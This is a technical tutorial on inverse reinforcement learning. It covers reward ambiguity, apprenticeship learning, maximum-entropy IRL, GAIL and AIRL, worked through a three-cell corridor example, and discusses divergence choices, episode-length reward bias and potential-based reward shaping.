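# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its robustness to density-estimation error

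## What does it mean to recover a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and converts the classifier's output into the learner's reward. That output estimates a ratio between two probability densities, and such estimates become inaccurate when demonstrations are few, noisy or unlike the learner's behaviour. How much this error matters depends on what a recovered reward is supposed to be, which researchers had studied for well over a decade before anyone used a classifier for IRL.

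### A corridor with three cells

The usual setting is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of three cells. It has two actions, left and right, each of which moves it one cell, or leaves it where it is if a wall is in the way. Each step spent in cell 3 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and its *return* is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at time $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Reinforcement learning is the search, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest return. In this corridor, the best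 policy is to always go right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent reaches cell 3 at time 2 and stays there, so the return is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid \pi)$$

For the always-right policy, this is 1 for pressing right in cell 1, 0.9 in cell 2, 8.1 in cell 3, and zero for every press of left. A second policy chooses its button by tossing a fair coin at each step. Its discounted visits to a cell equal the starts there plus 0.9 times the discounted visits that lead into it. This gives three linear equations, and the table below shows their solution. Each button accounts for half of the total in each cell.

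| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Fair coin | 4.36 | 3.10 | 2.54 | 2.54 |

Each row of visits sums to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, and many authors multiply by $1-\gamma$ to get a proper probability distribution. The return under any reward is just $\sum \rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same whatever the reward turns out to be. The converse link is as tight. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restate an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which one gets back by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. (In a state the policy never reaches, the division is zero by zero and the action stays open.)

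### Copying the actions, or asking what they were for

The obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Behaviour cloning* does this by supervised learning, fitting a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. According to Ho and Ermon, it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because its errors compound. One wrong action takes the learner to a state the expert seldom visited, where the policy had little training data and errs again. If a learner has a 1% chance of erring at each step and cannot recover from an error, it has a 37% chance of still being on the expert's path after a hundred steps.

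A reward is also useful because it can be reused when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that each button does the opposite of its label. The cloned policy keeps pressing right, so it stays in cell 1 forever and earns nothing. An agent that has the reward (1 for each step in cell 3) can retrain in the rewired corridor, learn to press left, and earn 8.1 as before. If the expert was imperfect, a learner can also use the reward to keep improving after the demonstrations run out.

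Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to know how they trade risk against benefit. A policy that reproduced the decisions would be of little use to her.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

All of this assumes that the demonstrations single out a reward, and they don't. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, the expert's included. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this degeneracy as a key issue of the field and characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets it out for an expert who takes action $a_1$ in every state, is

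$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

where $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and the sign means that no entry is negative. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the expert's return from each starting state. So the condition is that the expert's action always leads somewhere worth at least as much, on average, as any other action does.

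In the corridor, this reduces to two inequalities, $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. The true reward $(0,0,1)$ satisfies them, but so do $(0,0,0)$ and $(7,7,7)$. They also hold for $(-3,0,0)$, under which the agent wants only to leave cell 1 and then has no reason to prefer cell 3 to cell 2, and for $(0,-5,1)$, under which cell 2 is unpleasant but worth crossing once to reach cell 3. The demonstrations do rule out $(0,-10,1)$, because the penalty for crossing cell 2 would outweigh all later reward from cell 3, and the expert would have done better to stay in cell 1.

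If the reward can also depend on the action, more rewards fit the demonstrations. For example, a reward of 1 for pressing right in any cell also makes the expert optimal. In the rewired corridor, this reward keeps the agent pressing right against the wall of cell 1, as the cloned policy did. A reward can therefore fit every demonstration and still fail to transfer to a changed environment, which was the reason for recovering a reward instead of a policy.

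Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by adding preferences. They used linear programming to find the reward that maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, with a bound on the reward's size and a penalty on large values. For the corridor, with every reward between −1 and 1 and the gaps summed over the three cells, maximising the gaps alone gives $(-1,-1,1)$. A moderate penalty on the sum of absolute values sets the first two entries to zero, leaving $(0,0,1)$. This matches the true reward, but only because the true reward was sparse. If cell 2 had really had a negative reward, the same procedure would have returned the same answer.

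### Apprenticeship learning: matching the expert's totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) aims to match the expert's return without identifying the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$ of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. The return of a policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of its expected discounted feature totals. If a learner's totals lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1.

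Their algorithm keeps a list of policies and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin $t$. If $t \le \epsilon$, it stops. Otherwise, it solves a full reinforcement-learning problem with those weights as the reward, adds the resulting policy to the list, and returns to the first step. The first step is the same optimisation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two sets of points.

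We can run this by hand in the corridor, with one feature per cell. If we start from the coin-tossing policy, the best weights point from its visits to the expert's, along $(1-4.36,\ 0.9-3.10,\ 8.1-2.54)$, or $(-0.49, -0.32, 0.81)$ when scaled to length 1. The optimal policy for that reward always presses right. Its totals equal the expert's, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops, with a perfect policy and a reward that isn't the true one. If we start instead from a policy that always presses left, the same procedure gives $(-0.74, 0.07, 0.67)$. The sign of cell 2's reward depends on the arbitrary choice of starting policy because the weights describe how the expert differs from the policies tried so far, not what the expert values.

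Abbeel and Ng say as much: their guarantee concerns performance, and the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The guarantee itself is strong. With $k$ features, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This worst-case figure is about 11,500 demonstrations for three features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. In the corridor, one demonstration is enough because the expert always behaves the same way.

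In the experiments too, a few demonstrations were enough to bring the learner close to the expert, on a 128 by 128 grid where 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. The rival methods needed far more. The comparison somewhat favoured the method, though. One rival copied the expert's action in squares it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, so it could not generalise, and the features given to the learner matched the blocks of squares on which the true reward was constant.

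One of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner reproduced all five recognisably. The recovered weights mostly made sense. The collision weight was −0.08 for the polite style and +0.23 for the style that involved hitting as many cars as possible. In a third style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The collision weight for that style was +0.01, although the driver was neither seeking nor avoiding collisions.

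### Maximum entropy: reading noise as strength of preference

Matching feature totals leaves a second ambiguity, since many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to take the most random distribution over whole paths that still matches the expert's totals, on the ground that any other choice adds a preference for which the data give no warrant. Randomness here means *entropy*, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is largest when all options are equally likely. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer has a simple form. The probability of a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ is

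$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$. For random outcomes the paper uses an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Later work mostly states the idea as a property of the agent. In *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning the agent maximises

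$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

so that it earns a bonus for keeping its choices open, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between bonus and reward. Kang derives the solution for $\lambda = 1$. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, bonus included. The optimal policy is a *softmax*,

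$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

For general $\lambda$, we divide $Q$ by $\lambda$ inside the exponentials and multiply the logarithm by $\lambda$. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with probability 0.73 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.52 at $\lambda = 10$. In the corridor, with the true reward and $\lambda = 1$, the agent presses right with probability 0.67 in cell 1, 0.85 in cell 2 and 0.74 in cell 3.

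This changes what demonstrations can reveal. The logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between their values, so frequencies measure how strongly the expert prefers one action to another. The zero reward now makes a definite prediction, a fair coin in every cell, and an expert who favours right refutes it. Ho and Ermon write the resulting inference problem in terms of costs; in terms of rewards, it is to choose $r$ to minimise

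$$\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is its discounted return and $H(\pi)$ its discounted entropy. This is the gap between the best that any policy could do, bonus included, and what the expert earned. For the expert who always presses right, the zero reward leaves a gap of 6.93 and the true reward a gap of 3.02.

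Multiplying the true reward by ten, though, reduces the probability of pressing left to about 0.001, and multiplying it by a hundred reduces it further. Under this model, an expert who never presses left appears to have an infinitely strong preference. The same happens with a noisy expert whose few demonstrations include no left press by chance, so the fit needs some constraint on the size of the reward. Some ambiguity also remains because reward shaping, which adds certain terms that depend only on the states before and after a step, leaves even the softmax policy unchanged.

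Interpreting noise as preference is an assumption. Kang proves that a quite different model from econometrics, in which the agent always takes the best option but receives small private shocks to its payoffs, produces exactly the same behaviour. In that case, both models imply the same reward. But if the expert's mistakes have some other cause, such as tiredness that makes errors more likely late in a trip, the inferred reward will include them as if they were preferences.

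Ziebart and colleagues tested their version on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing each route by 22 features such as road type and number of turns. On unseen trips, the model's likeliest route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.7% for the best competing method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. This is a modest improvement in prediction, but the drivers' true reward is unknown, so the data can't show whether the model's learned penalty for a left turn matches theirs.

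### Measuring the distance between two policies

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose that in some state the expert presses right with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{learner}) = 0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.37$, while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{expert}) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$, so KL divergence is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that happens under $p$.

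With two actions, the entropy of a choice is $\log 2$ minus its KL divergence from a fair coin, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty on that divergence. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood, as Ziebart and colleagues do with paths, minimizes the KL divergence from the observed data to the model.

### A reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward

Both methods must work out how an agent would behave under each reward they consider. Abbeel and Ng solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for each new set of weights, and ran 30 rounds of this in the driving simulator, on a simplified version of the problem. Ziebart and colleagues adjust $\theta$ in the direction of the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. They compute the learner's totals under the current reward with a backward sweep through the states and then a forward one. This is feasible on a road map,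 where every junction is known in advance, but not for a robot that sees through a camera and has no table of transition probabilities. Such a robot needs a new round of trial and error for each candidate reward, and the search for a good reward may go through a great many candidates.

Ho and Ermon, who in 2016 called many IRL algorithms "extremely expensive to run", also proved that if nothing restricts or penalises the choice of reward, running entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on the inferred reward returns a policy whose occupancy measure is exactly the expert's. The reward is raised where the learner visits less often than the expert and lowered where it visits more often, until the two occupancy measures match. Someone who wants only the policy could therefore skip the inner reinforcement learning problem and move the learner's occupancy measure directly towards the expert's,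 provided they could tell from samples alone where the two still differ.

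## How does a classifier produce a reward signal?

A classifier can find those differences from samples. Ho and Ermon used one in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). In a GAN, one neural network, the *generator*, produces samples, such as images, while a second, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. GAIL replaces the real data with the expert's state-action pairs and the generator with the learner's policy.

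### One round of GAIL

The discriminator $D(s,a)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so their formulas have $D$ and $1-D$ swapped.) The learner starts with a randomly initialised policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
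2. Adjust the discriminator to raise the average of $\log D$ over the expert's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the learner's. This is logistic regression, with a neural network in place of a weighted sum.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which grows with $D$.
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with a step of reinforcement learning, and return to step 1.

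An ordinary GAN does not need step 4 because the generator can follow the gradient of the discriminator's output directly. In GAIL, the states the policy reaches depend on the environment, which the learner cannot differentiate through. The learner therefore gets only a number for each pair and must learn by trial and error how to get higher numbers.

Steps 2 and 4 are each a single small update, so GAIL does not have to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward. For step 4, Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one so that noise in the estimated gradient cannot move the policy far.

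The learner should not try to match exactly an expert occupancy measure estimated from a finite set of demonstrations. It would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the data, which in a large environment means most pairs. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar pairs, so a pair close to the demonstrations can still earn a good reward. Abbeel and Ng's reward functions, which are weighted sums of features, also generalise, but they fail if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour.

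### The best possible discriminator

Write $p$ for the expert's density at a state-action pair and $q$ for the learner's, meaning their occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. With unlimited data, step 2 maximises

$$V(D)=\sum_{s,a}\big[p\log D+q\log(1-D)\big].$$

If $D$ can take any value at each pair, we can maximise each term separately. The derivative of a term is $p/D - q/(1-D)$, which is zero at

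$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+q(s,a)},$$

and the term is concave in $D$, so this is a maximum. Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*) = p/q$. This is the *density ratio*, and its logarithm, $\ell = \log(p/q)$, is the quantity a neural classifier computes just before it squashes its output into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the expert's density at some state-action pair is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1. Then $D^* = 0.75$, the log ratio is $\log 3 = 1.10$, and GAIL's reward is $-\log(0.25) = 1.39$. The discriminator estimates the ratio from samples of the two policies without estimating either density separately.

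Now substitute $D^*$ back into $V$. With $m = (p+q)/2$ for the average of the two densities, each denominator is $2m$, and

$$V(D^*)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[p\log\frac{p}{2m}+q\log\frac{q}{2m}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)-\log 4.$$

Half the sum of the two KL terms is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even if the two policies have no state-action pair in common. So $V(D^*)$ is twice this divergence minus $\log 4$, and it reaches its minimum of about $-1.39$ only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. A policy that minimizes the best discriminator's score therefore matches the expert.

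This argument requires an optimal discriminator in every round. According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), the procedure in the original GAN result alternates between training the discriminator to convergence and making small generator updates. GAIL also makes small policy updates, but it gives the discriminator only one gradient step per round, so in practice it only approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

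### The corridor again

We can compute the best discriminator exactly in the three-cell corridor, with the always-right policy as the expert and the coin-tossing policy as the learner. The table gives the result and two other rewards that researchers derive from the same discriminator.

| Pair | Expert $p$ | Learner $q$ | $D^*$ | $\log D^*$ | Log ratio $\ell$ | $-\log(1-D^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
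| Right in cell 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −1.16 | −0.78 | 0.38 |
| Right in cell 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 | −1.00 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Right in cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.86 | −0.15 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Left in any cell | 0 | 0.22, 0.16 or 0.13 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |

Every column makes right better than left, so the learner will improve. But pressing right in cell 1 has a negative log ratio, although the expert always does exactly that. The learner's presses of left keep returning it to cell 1, so it presses right there more often than the expert, who leaves after one step. The reward depends on how often the learner does something compared with the expert, and it changes as the learner changes. (With real data, the infinite entries become large negative numbers whose size depends on the classifier's fit, a problem for later.)

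Once the learner always presses right, $D^*$ is ½ at every pair that either policy visits. In all three cells, the log ratio is then 0 and $-\log(1-D^*)$ is 0.69. The final discriminator therefore doesn't show that the expert wanted to be in cell 3.

### Which divergence does each reward minimise?

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) split producing a reward into two steps. The first estimates the density ratio, and the second, *reward assignment*, turns that ratio into the learner's reward. The choice of assignment determines which measure of distance from the expert's policy the learner reduces.

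A policy step treats the current reward as fixed and shifts visits towards pairs where it is high. To decrease a given divergence as fast as possible, the reward at each pair should equal minus the derivative of the divergence with respect to $q$, give or take a constant. For $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ the derivative is $\log(q/p)+1$, so the matching reward is the log ratio. The same calculation for the other two forms gives:

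| Reward | As a function of $\ell$ | Divergence it reduces | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | Jensen–Shannon | always positive |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $\ell$ | KL(learner ‖ expert) | either |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | KL(average ‖ expert) | always negative |

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) also pairs GAIL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the log ratio with KL(learner ‖ expert), often called the *reverse* KL divergence. However, it writes GAIL's reward as $\log D$ while using a discriminator whose output is high for the expert. With that labelling, the Jensen–Shannon reward is $-\log(1-D)$, as in the table of Chirra and colleagues. This slip is easy to make because papers label the classes in both directions, and it reverses the sign of the reward.

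All these distances are *f-divergences*, which have the form $\sum q\,f(p/q)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any of them is a reasonable target because policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar returns. The choice still matters when the learner can't match the expert exactly.

For example, suppose an expert driver steers left around an obstacle 49% of the time, right 49%, and straight ahead 2%. One learner goes left 98% of the time and takes each of the other options 1% of the time. Another picks among the three options at random, so it hits the obstacle on a third of its trips. Measured by reverse KL divergence, the learner that goes left is closer to the expert (0.63 against 0.68). The random learner is closer when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.10 against 0.19) or by KL(expert ‖ learner) (0.32 against 1.58). In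 *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue for the reverse KL divergence because in many tasks it is enough to imitate one of the expert's ways of doing something. They show that GAIL and behaviour cloning often interpolate between several.

Adversarial methods do better than behaviour cloning with few demonstrations, and Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the states the expert visits, as well as the actions taken there, contributes most to this advantage. The other possible explanation was the choice of divergence, since cloning minimises KL(expert ‖ learner) over the actions in each state. To separate the two explanations, they built FAIRL, an adversarial variant meant to minimise KL(expert ‖ learner) over state-action pairs.

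FAIRL is an imperfect test for this comparison. Its reward is $-\ell e^{\ell}$, whose average over the learner's visits is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. But a policy step holds the reward fixed, and the fixed reward that decreases this divergence fastest is $e^{\ell}$. FAIRL gives $-1.39$ to a state-action pair that the expert visits twice as often as the learner, and $+0.35$ to one that the expert visits half as often, so it pushes the learner the wrong way in both cases. The finding about states is plausible, but the paper's abstract is too strong in saying "conclusively" if the finding depends on FAIRL being a clean test of the divergence.

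### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The derivations determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Each policy's densities sum to 1, so adding 5 to the reward at every state-action pair raises every policy's average reward by 5 and leaves their ranking unchanged. For KL(learner ‖ expert), the general f-divergence recipe of Ghasemipour and colleagues gives the reward $\ell - 1$, which is therefore equivalent to $\ell$.

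Adding a constant to the reward at each step stops being harmless when episodes can end. When a robot falls over or an agent reaches its goal, the usual code gives it zero reward from then on, so a positive constant rewards the agent for every step it stays in the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the common reward functions all have a bias of this kind.

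Their example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Half of each policy's moves are from 1 to 2, so $D^* = 1/2$ for that move. The move to the goal is half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so $D^* = 2/3$. The expert never makes the move back, so $D^* = 0$. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 0.69 for the move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the learner's has 2.44, so the learner has an incentive to keep looping even though the discriminator classifies the move back correctly. The direct route has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

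The reward $\log D$ has the opposite fault. Because it is negative at every step, an agent that should stay upright for as long as possible can get a higher return by falling at once. Kostrikov and colleagues note that this form suits tasks the agent should finish quickly, and that it can give good results on them even without expert demonstrations. In those cases, the agent solves the task because the negative reward pushes it to finish sooner.

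The log ratio can be positive or negative, but its average over the learner's own visits is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is never positive. Early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the two policies apart, this average is far below zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

They fix this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and training the discriminator on both policies' visits to it. The learner then receives a learned reward after finishing instead of an arbitrary zero. If we add this state to the example and count discounted visits, with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, the expert's direct route earns 70.0, more than the loop's 69.0.

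### How well GAIL did in 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run using 17 controls. They trained the experts by TRPO on the true cost and gave the learners demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL scored 4,516 from four demonstrations, against 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning with 240 demonstrations reached less than 60% of the expert's score.

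On Reacher, however, in which an arm moves to a target, behaviour cloning did better than GAIL. With four demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, which was worse than the −43 of a random policy. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.

Two features of the set-up favoured GAIL. First, the demonstrations contained only every twentieth step of each episode. Kostrikov and colleagues say researchers drop steps to make imitation harder, and they found behaviour cloning competitive when the demonstrations were full episodes. Second, GAIL's reward is always positive, and in most of the walking tasks the episode ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can often solve such a task with any strictly positive reward. Half-cheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so the result on that task is better evidence that the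 discriminator provides a useful reward.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many steps in the environment: 25 million for most of the walking tasks and 75 million for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon compare this to the number TRPO needed to train the experts using the true cost function.

### Putting a reward-like function inside the discriminator

Someone who wants the expert's reward is left with a constant when GAIL succeeds. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the adversarial loop but restricted the form of the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, uses

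$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Its probabilities are known, so training adjusts only the function $f$. The log-odds of this discriminator are

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and AIRL uses them as the learner's reward. Averaged over the learner's actions, $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. The policy step is therefore entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, as in the previous section, with $f$ in the place of the reward.

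When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again ½ everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f}=\pi_E$. If the expert presses right with probability 0.9 in some state, $f$ is −0.11 for right and −2.30 for left, whereas GAIL's reward would be 0.69 for both. A new agent trained from scratch to maximise $f$ plus the entropy bonus will learn to press right with probability 0.9.

The formula comes from *energy-based models*, which assign each object a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is a learned energy. The maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues is an energy-based model of paths, in which a path's energy is minus its total reward. Fitting this model is hard because its normalising constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible paths. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016)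 showed that a sample-based algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's density as an extra input.

For a whole path $\tau$, substituting the energy model for $p$ in $D^* = p/(p+q)$ gives $e^{f(\tau)}/(e^{f(\tau)}+\pi(\tau))$, with $\log Z$ absorbed into $f$. The learner doesn't have to compute $Z$, because a wrong constant in $f$ would shift the log-odds of every path and make the classifier worse, so training corrects it. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both densities and cancel in the ratio, so the learner doesn't need a model of the environment. The log-odds of a path are then the sum of $f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over its steps, plus a constant.

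Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies whole paths easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. With 50 demonstrations on the half-cheetah, a policy trained with this discriminator scored −671, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,840 for AIRL, which classifies single steps.

AIRL takes one step's term out of the sum and uses it as the log-odds for that step. Kang points out that this is a surrogate, since a true classifier of single steps would have to account for all the ways of arriving at them. We can see what the shortcut leaves out by solving for the best $f$ against a given learner. Write $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of discounted time that the expert and the learner spend in state $s$. Since $e^{f}/\pi$ has to equal the density ratio,

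$$f^*(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

If the expert spends three times as much of its time in a state as the learner does, this adds 1.10 to $f$ for every action there. The extra term disappears when the two policies match. Until then, $f$ depends on both the expert's choices and where the learner spends its time.

Even after a perfect match, $\log\pi_E$ is the *advantage* of an action over the value of the state, not a reward. By the softmax formula, it equals $Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$, and $Q$ includes all the reward the agent expects to receive later in this particular environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a correction for the value of states, and proved that under certain conditions the reward part equals the expert's reward up to a constant.

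## Can the learned reward be kept and used again?

The reward can be discarded after training if only the policy is needed, but training a new agent requires a reward that still ranks actions. GAIL's final reward does not rank actions, because its ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere by the end of training. A new agent trained on the resulting constant reward with an entropy bonus would choose each of the two actions with probability ½ in every cell of the corridor.

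Stopping early doesn't help much, because a discriminator from the middle of training reflects the learner at that point. Fu and colleagues report that learned rewards tend to explain behaviour only near the current policy and "forget" the signal they gave to earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. They mixed samples from the learner's previous 20 iterations into the training of AIRL's discriminator, which they say reduces the problem somewhat.

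### Retraining on AIRL's score

AIRL's optimal score, the advantage $f = \log \pi_E$, at least ranks actions. But Kang points out that econometricians estimate the same quantity directly from how often people choose each option. A perfectly cloned policy would contain the same information.

The corridor expert with an entropy bonus ($\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$) usually presses right but sometimes left. A new agent then trains on $f$ in the rewired corridor, with the same bonus. If the future is worth 0 from every cell, then $Q = \log \pi_E$ and the exponentials $e^{Q}$ add up to 1 in each cell. Each cell's value is the logarithm of that sum, which is 0, as assumed. The softmax equations have only one solution, so the agent's best policy is $\pi_E$.

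This argument holds whatever the buttons do, so the agent copies the expert's button presses in any environment. In the rewired corridor, those presses mostly take it away from cell 3. It earns 0.42 there, compared with 2.54 for choosing buttons by coin toss and 5.63 for an agent retrained on the true reward.

### Reward shaping

The advantage is one of many rewards that explain the expert equally well. Ng, Harada and Russell described the basic reason in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

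$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along a path, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions can't affect. The best policy stays the same. This is *potential-based shaping*, and engineers use it deliberately to speed up learning.

If the shaped reward is computed from the state the agent actually reaches, the shaping terms cancel in any environment. They may not cancel in a new environment if the learner stores the reward as a function of state and action, because the stored reward then contains a prediction of where each action leads. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, button a leads to A and button b leads to B. The agent then returns to S, with a reward of +1 from A or −1 from B. With $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B, shaping moves these rewards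 one step earlier, so that pressing a gives +1, pressing b gives −1, and returning to S gives 0. The best policy is still to press a. But if someone swaps the two buttons, an agent with the stored shaped reward keeps pressing a, reaches B, and gets a true reward of −1 each time it returns to S.

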